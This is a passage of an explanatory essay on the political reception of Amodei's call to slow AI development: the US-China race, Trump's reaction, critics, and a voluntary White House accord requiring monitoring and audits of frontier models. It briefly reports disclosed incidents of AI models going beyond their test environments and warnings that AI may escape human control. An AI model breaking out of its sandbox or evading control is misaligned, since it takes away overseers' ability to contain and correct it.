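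If China is only six or seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, that limit doesn't leave room for a slowdown of a year or two. To slow down that long, Amodei would need a larger lead, an agreement with China, or confirmation that Chinese companies slow down when American ones do. This helps explain why an essay about slowing down also called for tighter chip controls.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within days. Trump responded the day after it appeared. According to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that were raising things that wouldn't happen. He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. *Donald Trump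 says attempts to limit AI part of ‘sick conspiracy’* (Price, 2026) reported that his language became harsher on the Monday. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was more accommodating. He wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but not at the expense of the country's lead over China.

Trump accepted Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would be a disaster but rejected the other half of his message. He already feared a Chinese lead before the essay, and had postponed an executive order in May for much the same reason. But the essay made that view easier for him to keep. He can keep repeating a slogan, while a critic who agrees about the danger has to argue the technical question of how much America can slow down without losing its lead.

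Several critics objected to the premise itself. Bauschard, who agrees that America can't simply stop, asks what it would mean to lead in AI. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers, and a better benchmark score doesn't give a country the capacity to build drones. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that the same systems would obey the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei partly answers this by saying that Chinese projects could also lose control of their AI. That makes a Chinese lead dangerous in two ways, but it doesn't explain how a modest lead would turn into domination.

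The New Indian Express makes the related complaint that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In the Leuven model's terms, he assumes "Subversion" and tries to end it with export controls, which don't end it in the model. By the article's count, he spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

Others distrusted the source of the warning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition between companies was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, replied that the two leading companies didn't need anybody's permission to slow down. Either company could slow down alone, but it would lose customers to its rivals, and an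 agreement between the two might break competition law.

On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay appeared, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that build the most advanced models are to monitor what those models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

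The accord is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Amodei later wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The resemblance is limited, because the accord's auditors visit companies rather than work inside them, and its published terms don't limit the speed of development. His essay may also have had little to do with the resemblance. The accord asks companies to make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which models went beyond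 their test environments. Those incidents could have led to the accord without his essay, just as Mythos had led to the order on testing in June.

The essay also drew criticism in China, where the state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper would probably have criticised any American plan, but Amodei made that easier by asking for tighter chip controls in the same essay. He needed the promise to stay ahead of China to get a hearing in Washington, but it gave Beijing a ready reason to dismiss the rest.
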